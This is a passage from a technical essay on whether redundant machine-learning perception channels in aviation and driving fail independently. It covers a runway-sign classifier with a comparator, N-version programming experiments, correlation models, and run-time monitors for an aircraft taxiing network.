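| A1. Two dissimilar networks detect signs independently | Built both networks, behind one camera |
| A2. A comparator blocks the output if the networks differ by more than a tolerance | Built it |
| A3. The networks have different architectures | Used YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN |
| A4. The networks have independent training and test data | Used two simulators, but measured the networks' agreement on FlightGear images |
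| A5. The networks use different programming languages | Used MATLAB and Python |
| A6. The networks run on dissimilar electronic hardware | Reported no result |
| A7. Different individuals implement the networks | Assigned different developers |
| A8. Different individuals or groups verify the networks | Reported no result |

Using different languages gives less protection here than it would in finished avionics, because the group never produced the code that would run on an aircraft. If a later team converted both networks with the same code generator, a fault in that generator could affect both. Dmitriev has a professional interest in the tools and the rules. DGLR's *Christoph Torens Panel Session* (2025) lists him as a certification engineer at MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, and as a member of the group writing ARP6983.

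### What the comparator accepts

The comparator, which Dmitriev and colleagues call a safety monitor, checks that the networks report the same class of sign and that their boxes overlap sufficiently. If both checks succeed, it passes on the YOLOv2 output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

It measures overlap as intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. The threshold is 0.32.

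This is a loose tolerance. If two boxes of equal size have width *w* and one is shifted sideways by a distance *d*, they share a strip of width *w* − *d* and together cover a strip of width *w* + *d*, so the score is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*). The score stays above 0.32 until *d* reaches 0.68/1.32, or about 52%, of the width. The two networks can therefore place a sign half its width apart and still pass. Two boxes with the same centre and shape also pass if one has only a third of the other's area.

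The level D study used a stricter criterion, counting a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the true box by more than 50%. If this also means intersection over union, a box of the right size can be shifted sideways by less than a third of its width. If the YOLOv2 box were shifted by 40% and the Faster R-CNN box were perfect, the YOLOv2 detection would be wrong by the group's earlier criterion, but the comparator would still pass it on. In the level D study, a conventional character-recognition program cropped the image to the box before reading the sign's text. Cropping to this YOLOv2 box would cut off 40% of the sign.

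The class check cannot detect when both networks misclassify the same sign. The level D network distinguishes only two classes, mandatory and information, and Faster R-CNN had to match its outputs, so if both networks are wrong, they must assign the same class. With ten classes, two networks that erred for different reasons would often assign different classes.

### How the group chose the threshold

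Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold to keep the system's availability above 95%. They ran both networks on the FlightGear test images and fitted the overlap scores with a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. The parameters were 5.88 and 3.01, which give a mean of 5.88/8.89, or 0.66, matching the reported mean. The reported standard deviation of 0.54 must be a mistake, because these parameters give about 0.15, and no quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.66 can have a standard deviation above 0.47.

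Only about 2% of scores on the fitted curve fall below 0.32, and a threshold of 0.39 would still have accepted 95%. The lower threshold of 0.32 may allow for images on which the networks disagree about the class, since those also reduce availability.

An availability target sets how often the comparator may block an output, but it does not show how many wrong outputs get through. To measure that, the researchers would have to compare each output with the true label and count the wrong ones that pass at each threshold. A designer could then weigh the wrong outputs blocked against the correct ones lost. Dmitriev and colleagues do not report this count or how often both networks were wrong on the same image.

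They do suggest that the distribution of the scores is consistent with the networks' dissimilarity. But two networks can draw slightly different boxes around every easy sign and still both miss the same signs in fog. The choice of test images also makes the scores harder to interpret. YOLOv2 was trained on FlightGear images and Faster R-CNN on X-Plane images, so part of the disagreement may come from Faster R-CNN's lack of training on FlightGear's graphics. Both the overlap and the availability could be quite different at a real airport.

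### The 23 objectives

To test the design against level C, the group examined 23 objectives from DO-178C and its supplement on model-based development that level C adds to level D. They met 14 directly, mostly by testing the networks and by peer review. Another four concern tests of the executable code, and the group covered these by testing the network models instead, because they hadn't installed the networks on aircraft hardware. They list the remaining five as justified by the architecture:

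- **Derived requirements.** Developers must identify low-level requirements that do not follow from a higher one and report them to the safety engineers.
- **Traceability.** Developers must be able to trace each low-level requirement to a high-level one.
- **Coverage of low-level requirements.** The tests must exercise all of them.
- **Statement coverage.** The tests must execute every statement in the program.
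- **Data and control coupling.** The tests must exercise the ways in which software components exchange data and call one another.

In their detailed table, Dmitriev and colleagues rely on the architecture for only the first four of the five objectives. For the fifth, coupling, they say that traditional analysis could meet the objective and that they left source code out of the study. Meeting that objective therefore still requires conventional work.

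These four objectives help developers find behaviour that nobody intended. A network might have learned to recognise signs partly by the grass behind them. Tracing and coverage can't expose this, but a second network may, if it doesn't also rely on grass. The argument therefore relies on comparing the two networks' outputs during taxiing instead of searching for unintended behaviour during development.

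The formal argument depends entirely on the two networks being independent. If a regulator accepts that they are, both can be held to level D, where none of the four objectives applies. If the regulator rejects the claim, both go back to level C with four objectives unmet. EASA might reject it simply because the agency forbids lowering levels inside one AI/ML constituent. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) observe that the aviation literature gives relatively little guidance on how architecture affects the allocation of safety requirements. The ED-324 standard may eventually offer a simpler route, because its first edition will cover learned functions at level C.

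### What the two networks still share

Delseny and colleagues list five ways to make learned components differ and the weakness each addresses. The last column of the table applies their list to the sign classifier.

| Difference in | Protects against | Sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Corrupted or noisy training data | Two simulators, one list of data requirements |
| Model | Weaknesses of one kind of model | Two architectures, both convolutional networks |
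| Implementation | Faults in a development framework | MATLAB and Python frameworks |
| Inputs | Local weaknesses of a component | One camera and one pre-processing step |
| Hardware | Hardware failures | Required, but no result reported |

The shared input is the most obvious gap. If the video stream freezes, both networks analyse the same old image and their outputs may match, much as the readings of the two frozen vanes did before the Perpignan accident. Engineers can develop the camera and its pre-processing to level C by conventional methods, and a check for repeated images is easy to write. Neither measure helps when a working camera delivers a misleading image, for instance when low sun washes out the colour of a sign.

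The two training sets also share a single list of requirements, although they come from separate simulators. The list specifies three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), four kinds of weather, distances of 10 to 16 metres from the sign, and camera heights of 1 to 1.9 metres. If the list omits a condition, both training sets may lack it. Under the level D requirements, which the group kept, the system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away, so signs between 16 and 75 metres could be difficult for both networks.

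Both networks also learned from simulated images. Rendered signs may lack the dirt, fading and damage of real ones, so both networks could fail on the same worn sign. The YOLOv2 network's earlier training on YouTube frames appears to have given it a little protection, but Dmitriev and colleagues mention only X-Plane images for Faster R-CNN. A reviewer would also want to know whether the two simulators take their signs from the same airport data. Developers commonly start both architectures from weights trained on the same public collection of photographs, and if that happened here, the networks would share some of their training data.

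The group's catalogue contains 552 images, 48 of them with snow. Even if the networks had never failed together on any of the 552 images, and every image were an independent trial, the 3/*n* rule would support only a claim that they fail together on fewer than about 0.5% of images. Delseny and colleagues list as an open question whether engineers can rely on several dissimilar learned systems at all, and how to assess their dissimilarity.

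### Missed signs and emergency braking

The comparator passes a sign only if both networks detect it. This rule works poorly for warnings because it makes missed signs more likely. If both networks miss a "no entry" sign, the comparator has nothing to compare. If only one misses it, the comparator blocks the other's correct detection, although an "invalid" flag could at least prompt the crew to look outside.

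Later work on emergency braking makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) assessed a braking system that relies on a vision network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) adapted the design and corrected parts of the assessment. Pai's version has one camera and one network, which he calls the weakest arrangement for both reliability and safety. He treats a missing alert as a minor failure because the pilot is still responsible for seeing the signs, and he leaves automatic braking out of the calculation.

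The system relies on repeated images instead of a second network. At 30 knots, an aircraft moves 15.4 metres per second. It travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. With a maximum detection distance of 85 metres, that leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign, which is enough for 12 images at ten per second. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12.

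Pai allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in a fraction *p* of images, and these misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images is

Σ C(12, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *k*), for *k* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. At *p* = 0.1, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000, which meets the target. It reaches the limit at *p* = 0.124. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues had used a less precise formula and allowed *p* to be as high as 0.19, with five detections enough for confirmation. By Pai's formula, that combination misses about 4 signs in 10,000, twice his limit.

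Suppose the 2023 comparator checks each image before the system counts it. If each network independently misses the sign in 10% of images, both find it in 81%, so *p* rises to 0.19. With six detections still required, the system misses the sign about 29 times in 10,000, almost 60 times as often as with one network. Accepting a detection from either network would lower *p* to 0.01 and make misses extremely rare, but would also cause more false alarms. A designer who wants the second network to prevent runway incursions would therefore choose a different comparator from the one Dmitriev and colleagues built.

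All these figures were calculated as if the images were independent, but Pai acknowledges that successive images are not. In the worst case, the network finds the sign in all 12 images or in none, and the system then misses it with probability 0.1, 500 times the limit. Pai defends the formula for setting requirements, but says that engineers must verify the finished system with realistic sequences of dependent images. A network could meet the 10% requirement for single images and still fail that verification.

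Pai also calculates that checking the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points would take at least 26,393 independent images, nearly 50 times as many as in the 2023 catalogue. These should include distant signs, because an aircraft at 30 knots needs about 20 metres just to brake and cannot stop in time if its networks first recognise the sign at 16 metres.

### Adding a second camera

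A second camera would remove one shared cause of failure. Commercial aircraft already carry cameras that help pilots during approach, landing and taxiing, though these rarely qualify for operational credit, according to Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*.

Suppose each network has its own camera and pre-processing, and the cameras are identical and sit side by side. This pair can catch a fault that affects only one of them, such as an insect on the lens, condensation in the housing, a loose connector or a frozen video stream. Fog, darkness and glare still affect both in nearly the same way.

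The comparator would also need changes, because a nearby sign appears at different places in the two images. The shift in pixels is *fB*/*Z*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the cameras and *Z* the distance to the sign. In the level D study, the network received images 128 pixels wide, and the requirements covered signs up to 20 degrees to either side. A camera that covers exactly this range has a focal length of 64/tan 20°, or about 176 pixels. If the cameras are 2 metres apart and the sign is 15 metres away, the shift is 23 pixels. Two perfect boxes around a sign 40 pixels wide would then score only 0.26, and the present comparator would reject them. It would have to convert each box into a position relative to the aircraft before comparing them. The sign's distance, and therefore its physical size, can also be calculated from the shift. The size could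 help to identify false signs, such as a large advertisement on a distant hangar that might look like a sign to both networks.

Placing the cameras farther apart helps when a vehicle, spray or part of the aircraft blocks one view, but it helps less against low sun. The sun is so far away that it appears at the same place in the images from two cameras pointing in the same direction, unless the airframe shades one of them. The angle between the sun and the sign differs between the cameras, but if they are 3 metres apart, the difference is at most 11 degrees for a sign 15 metres away and 2 degrees for one 75 metres away.

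A thermal infrared camera adds a physical difference. It records the heat that surfaces emit instead of reflected light, so it works in darkness. However, the networks must tell mandatory signs from information signs, which differ in background colour, and red and yellow panels at the same temperature may look alike in a thermal image. The infrared channel might therefore confirm that a sign is present but not its class. Its network would also need infrared training images.

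GPS World's *Research Roundup* describes a landing method, tried on real flight data, that fuses visible and infrared images to improve availability and accuracy. The fusion produces a single result, so it doesn't give a comparator two separate optical outputs. The C2Land project's automatic landing system for small airfields also used two cameras, but its integrity check compares the optical position with the satellite navigation position. If the two differ too much, the system warns the pilot, breaks off the landing and climbs, according to Vision Systems Design's *Dual-camera vision system designed to allow automatic landings at small airfields*.

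A pair of cameras cannot detect that a sign is missing or wrong. If a contractor has removed a "no entry" sign during construction or installed the wrong panel, both cameras will deliver accurate images and both networks may read them correctly. Snow covering the whole face of a sign has much the same effect. To detect the error, the system would need other information, such as a stored airport map and the aircraft's satellite position.

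## Experiments on whether separately built channels fail separately

Two developers built networks for the runway sign classifier using different tools and images, on the assumption that the networks would make different mistakes. Software engineers made the same assumption about ordinary programs in the 1970s. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on every input, and a voter takes the majority result.

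### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote versions of the decision program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 simulated radar echoes as points in a plane, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote eighteen, all in Pascal. They were told not to discuss the project with one another.

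Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random cases, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases in an earlier study. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the 28th program's.

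Six of the programs never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases.

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To calculate how many coincidences chance would produce, Knight and Leveson started from each program's own failure rate. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a case is

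P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability P₁ that exactly one fails follows in a similar way. What remains, 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that at least two fail. It comes to about 126 in a million, so the programs failed together ten times as often as independence predicts. Chance would scatter the count around 126 with a standard deviation of about 11, and the observed count lies 100.5 standard deviations above it. A distance of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

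Programs from different universities also shared failures. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million test cases, and program 20, from Irvine, also failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed together even once. Their failure counts give an error correlation of about 0.59.

### What the programmers got wrong

The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Many of the faults that occurred in only one program were slips, such as a forgotten assignment, while the shared faults were more often misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more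 than one student forgot one of these two cases when testing for it. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson had cleaned up the specification after the earlier study and do not blame it for the coincident failures. Bishop attributes them to an effect of the task itself, which he calls error masking. The launch program combines many conditions with a logical OR, which is true if any one of them is true. A wrong value for one condition can therefore affect the result only when all the others are false. Every program receives the same input, so this happens in all of them at once, and even unrelated internal errors tend to surface on the same cases. Bishop estimates that masking could multiply coincident failures by ten or a hundred in this application, and considers it something of a worst case. The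 factor of ten is therefore a poor guide to how strongly failures in other programs would be correlated.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They objected that the programmers were students who had no prescribed development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification allowed little diversity. They also cited their own experiment with six flight-control programs, in which identical faults were rare.

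Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The students had tested their programs before the 200 cases, which were only an entry check. The programs' failure rates were lower than any the UCLA group had published, although harder test cases may explain part of the gap. The specification was short because it left out how to solve the problem. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which made the programs more alike.

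They also argued that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs ran that test and also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on its team.

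The objection about students is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson note that a participant with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with a student who had none, but one case proves little. They rejected the assumption of independent failures only for this one application, and did not say that multiple versions are useless.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed on average 698 times in a million, while a majority vote among three failed 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold. In the NASA data, the gain ranged from twofold to 64-fold, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated.

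Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry check. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but this is a small gain for programs with so many nominal differences.

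### Why isolated developers fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee offered a mathematical explanation in 1985, which *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) restates and extends. The model treats writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs the development process could have produced. Each input *x* has a difficulty θ(*x*), the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on it.

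Suppose two teams use the same process but never communicate. On a particular input *x*, their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in service gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ),

where *p* is the average of θ, and therefore the failure probability of one program, and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. A variance cannot be negative. The joint failure probability is therefore at least *p*², and it equals *p*² only if every input is equally difficult.

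The same reasoning applies to trained networks. Suppose that 1% of approaches are to a wet runway in low sun, and that a network trained a certain way has a 10% chance of misplacing the runway on each of these but is always right elsewhere. Each network then errs on one approach in 1,000. If the errors of two such networks were independent, both would fail together on one approach in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000. Keeping the two development teams further apart would not change this, because both networks are error-prone in the same conditions.

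Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later allowed the two channels to come from different processes, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure probability becomes

P(both fail) = *p*ₐ*p*ᵦ + Cov(θₐ, θᵦ).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both processes, but it can also be zero or negative. If channel B were a satellite receiver that had trouble only on approaches where the camera network did well, the two would never fail together. Channels built by deliberately different methods can therefore fail together less often than independent channels would, which separate teams using the same method cannot achieve on average. Salako and Strigini caution that two development processes always differ in some way, and that a difference is a reason to expect few joint failures only if it changes which inputs are difficult.

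Bishop describes a follow-up to a European experiment on reactor protection software, in which researchers switched on real faults in pairs and counted joint failures. Some pairs failed together far more often than chance would predict, and others far less often. In the pairs with strongly negative correlation, one program could fail only by outputting a wrong 1 and the other only by outputting a wrong 0, so at least one of them was right on every input.

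Complete isolation also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against different application software for the 777 partly because separating the teams would have hampered communication. According to Salako and Strigini, when a project manager answers one team's question and sends the answer to all of them, the answer can remove a fault from every version but also give everyone the same view of the problem. The best compromise may involve some communication between teams.

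### Joint failure and correlation

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how much the errors of neural networks coincide, because redundancy might reduce the enormous amount of testing that self-driving cars need.

Let *F*₁ be 1 when the first channel is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define *F*₂ in the same way for the second. If each channel is wrong with probability *p*, both variables have mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The product *F*₁*F*₂ is 1 only when both channels are wrong, so its mean is the joint failure probability. The mean of a product equals the covariance plus the product of the means:

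P(both wrong) = Cov(*F*₁, *F*₂) + *p*².

The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, whose product here is *p*(1 − *p*). Substituting this gives the formula that the earlier sections used:

P(both wrong) = ρ*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*².

For channels that are each wrong once in 1,000 inputs, the results are:

| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong | Improvement over one channel |
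|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 91-fold |
| 0.58 | 0.00058 | 1.7-fold |

Dividing the formula by *p* gives ρ + (1 − ρ)*p*, the chance that the second channel is wrong when the first one is. For accurate channels this is almost the same as ρ, so at a correlation of 0.58 the second channel is also wrong in about 58% of the cases where the first one is. In the example of the wet runway in low sun, ρ is about 0.1.

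### What two small networks share

The value of 0.58 comes from an experiment with handwritten letters. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on EMNIST, which contains these letters, and on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks in each pair could share or differ in their training images, their architecture and the method of setting their starting weights. They trained every combination ten times. The table averages the results over the architectures and starting weights, and its last column applies the formula to the measured values.

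| Collection | Training images | Correlation | Average accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Same | 0.71 | 91% | 6.5% |
| EMNIST | Separate | 0.58 | 90% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same | about 0.74 | 72% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate | about 0.65 | 66% | 26% |

Networks trained on separate images had a lower correlation but were also less accurate. On EMNIST the two effects nearly cancelled, and on CIFAR-10 the networks were wrong together more often than when they shared training images. The lower accuracy is puzzling because, according to the paper, every network used half of the training images whether or not the pair shared them. Something besides the separation may have differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about what separate data can achieve.

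Changing the architecture or the starting weights moved the correlation by about 0.01 at most, but both changes were slight. The alternative architecture had three convolutional layers (which detect local patterns in an image) instead of two, and the alternative starting weights came from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one. The experiment does not show that a very different architecture would have as little effect.

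Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight groups by how confident the two networks were. The correlation was about 0.25 in the least confident group for networks with separate data, and close to 1 in the most confident group. When both networks are highly confident, they nearly always give the same answer, so they are right or wrong together. A comparator would pass these shared errors, and the confidence scores would not reveal them either.

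### Forcing the errors apart

The researchers then tried to reduce the correlation during training. They penalised each network for assigning a high probability to a wrong answer that its partner had chosen, and varied the weight of this penalty. On EMNIST, a mild penalty reduced the correlation from about 0.7 to 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%, although each network alone became slightly less accurate. With the strongest penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but largely because the networks made more mistakes, and average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%.

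The results were similar with five networks. Without the penalty, at least one of the five was right on 96% of the images, and the best setting in the paper's comparison raised this to 97%. Five networks of the same accuracy with independent errors would have reached almost 100%.

Giving the networks different inputs helped more. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional digits by different angles and gave each of five networks its own flat projection, as a stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.24 without any penalty, and adding one barely helped. At the highest weight reported for these digits, the correlation fell to 0.15, but four of the five networks then misclassified more than 60% of the digits.

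These sensors are much simpler than real ones. Each viewed the same clean digit from a different angle, and the networks were wrong on 18% to 30% of the digits even without the penalty. The experiment included nothing like fog, which would affect two real cameras at once, or a radar that works through it. The result suggests only that changing the networks' inputs can separate their errors more than small changes in how they are trained.

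### How much data it takes to prove independence

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing two channels' errors are uncorrelated takes about as much data as testing the whole pair. A designer who wants to test each channel separately and multiply the two error rates needs to show this, so the approach saves little or no data.

Suppose two channels are allowed to be wrong together on at most one image in a million. If their errors are independent, they meet this target when each is wrong on at most one image in 1,000. Testing each channel on about 3,700 images without an error would demonstrate that rate. But a correlation of 0.001 between their errors would double the joint failure rate.

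An estimate of a correlation near zero from *N* independent images has a standard error of about 1/√*N*. To show with 95% confidence that ρ is below 0.001, even if it is really zero, the designer needs 1.645/√*N* ≤ 0.001, or about 2.7 million images. Testing the pair directly takes about 3 million images without a joint failure, by the 3/*n* rule. The two numbers are close because both kinds of evidence depend on joint failures, and independent channels would produce only about three of these in 3 million images.

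Under the paper's most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a driving system is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two perfectly independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. Correlations this low are rare in nature, according to the paper.

A modest test can refute a claim of independence if the channels' errors are strongly correlated, even though it cannot confirm independence to the precision that a safety case may need. In 10,000 images, two channels that each err once in 1,000 images would each make about ten errors. They would share about six of those errors if the correlation were 0.58, but probably none if the channels were independent.

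### Real cameras and lidar

Measurements from real sensors on road vehicles have since become available. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) compared a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Using nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, they ran one neural network on the camera images and another on the lidar data, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each network found. The correlations in the table are calculated from their counts.

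| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The overall correlation of 0.40 is lower than the values for two networks that use the same kind of image, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. It is still 40 times the 0.01 that Gottschalk and colleagues considered barely useful for reducing tests. Part of the correlation arises because greater distance makes objects harder for both sensors to find, as the Eckhardt and Lee model would predict, but the correlation remains positive within every distance band.

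Objects hidden behind others probably account for some of the rest. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that occlusion strongly affected every camera and lidar detector it examined on nuScenes, since an obstacle such as a van blocks both visible light and laser pulses. Other difficulties affect one sensor more than the other. In the data from Cao and colleagues, the camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, because a small cone returns few laser points.

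These figures cover missed objects but not false detections, and they come from networks that miss around half of the objects present, so nobody can infer from them how a channel that errs once in 10,000 inputs would behave. Ordinary recordings may also contain few equipment faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two kinds that can defeat camera, lidar and radar together. Software may freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it, and a calibration fault may shift the sensors' positions relative to one another while each still appears to work normally.

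Similar paired counts for radar or infrared are hard to find. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that even the best infrared configuration tested missed over 40% of drones. Misses were more frequent when the target was very small, the background was urban and cluttered, or the drone was close in temperature to its surroundings. An ordinary camera would also struggle with small targets and clutter, but not with matching temperatures. How often both sensors would miss the same drone depends on how common each condition is.

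### Larger networks and shared pretraining

Architecture matters more when the networks differ greatly. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested modern object detectors on 2,000 images per camera from a driving simulator. They counted missed and false objects as a share of all the objects involved, and recorded how many of these errors all channels shared. One network with one camera had an error rate of 19.4%. The rate of shared errors was 9.7% when five cameras, spaced 30 centimetres apart, fed the same network, and 4.4% when five different networks processed the same camera image.

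The choice of networks made a large difference even in pairs. Two members of the YOLO family shared errors on 14.5% of objects, compared with 7.1% for two detectors called FCOS and SSD. If the networks within each pair err equally often, these figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.2. This result is more encouraging for designers than the experiment with an extra layer, but it comes from a simulated town, which presents fewer unexpected situations than a real one. The counts also reflect what the best possible voter could recover, and a voter that does not know which channel is right will do worse.

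Networks can also share pretraining, as the two sign networks would if both started from weights trained on the same collection of photographs. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured the correlation between errors among 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The average correlation was 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models had the diversity of fewer than three independent models.

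*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model that accepts images and a text-only model related to its base model chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection agreed even more often, so a designer cannot rely on suppliers' names or product histories to establish independence.

The same paper reports that more accurate models agree more on their errors. Littlewood and colleagues had found conflicting evidence on this for ordinary programs. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting tended to improve reliability more once the least reliable programs were removed, but in the NASA data, more reliable programs seemed to gain less from voting. If accurate networks follow the second pattern, a correlation measured on early prototypes would understate that of the finished product, and the designer would have to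 measure it again after each round of training.

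## A taxiing network checked by satellite navigation and conventional vision

In the experiments with small networks, using different inputs reduced the overlap between errors more than small changes in training did. Darren Cofer's team at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace went further in a taxiing demonstration funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They checked a vision network against satellite navigation, inertial sensors and a conventional vision program. According to Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the system was meant to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to avoid stopping it unnecessarily.

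### A network with two outputs

The team built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to Collins Aerospace. Other researchers in the DARPA programme analysed TaxiNet, a Boeing network for the same task. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), TaxiNet takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates two numbers from each. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the painted centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. A hand-coded controller converts these numbers into a steering command. Boeing required the system to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

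The network is far too large to inspect weight by weight. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one for this task that has about 100 layers and more than two million weights, and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. But the network affects the steering only through the two estimates, and other instruments can measure the same quantities. A satellite receiver, for example, can help establish how far the aircraft is from a line whose position is known.

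### The four checks

Cofer's design has four monitors. Three estimate the cross-track error, and the fourth judges whether the camera image resembles the network's training data.

| Monitor | What it shares with the network | Errors it could catch | Errors it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Neither camera nor scene | Misread images, steering faults | Its own drift, wrong runway data |
| Conventional vision | Scene and apparently camera | Errors from gaps in the training data | Hidden paint, frozen video, a shifted camera |
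| Inertial sensors | Neither camera nor scene, except through the starting position | Sudden sideways movement | Slow drift, a wrong starting position |
| Unfamiliar-image detector | Camera, scene and training images | Unusual light or weather | Errors on familiar-looking images |

The GPS monitor is preferred. It integrates the velocity signal to calculate how far the aircraft has moved sideways, probably because ordinary satellite positions can be wrong by several metres, while the velocity is precise over short periods. Small velocity errors accumulate, however. If the measured sideways velocity is wrong by 5 centimetres per second, the position is wrong by 1.5 metres after 30 seconds. The monitor also needs the runway's direction, and an error of 0.1 degrees there adds about 1.7 metres for every kilometre travelled.

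Because this monitor measures where the aircraft goes, it can also detect faults outside the network. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility. Possible causes of a dangerous deviation include obscured centreline markings and a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the line. GPS could reveal either. A comparator that compared only two camera-based estimates might miss the first, and would miss the second until the aircraft had moved off the line.

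The conventional vision monitor looks for the centreline with edge and pattern detection. Programmers wrote its rules, so a gap in the network's training data does not affect it. If the network had not been trained on afternoon images and mistook a long shadow for the line, this monitor might still find the paint. Snow over the paint would hide the line from both the network and the monitor. The design uses the vision monitor when GPS is unavailable or when the estimated GPS error is larger than the vision error.

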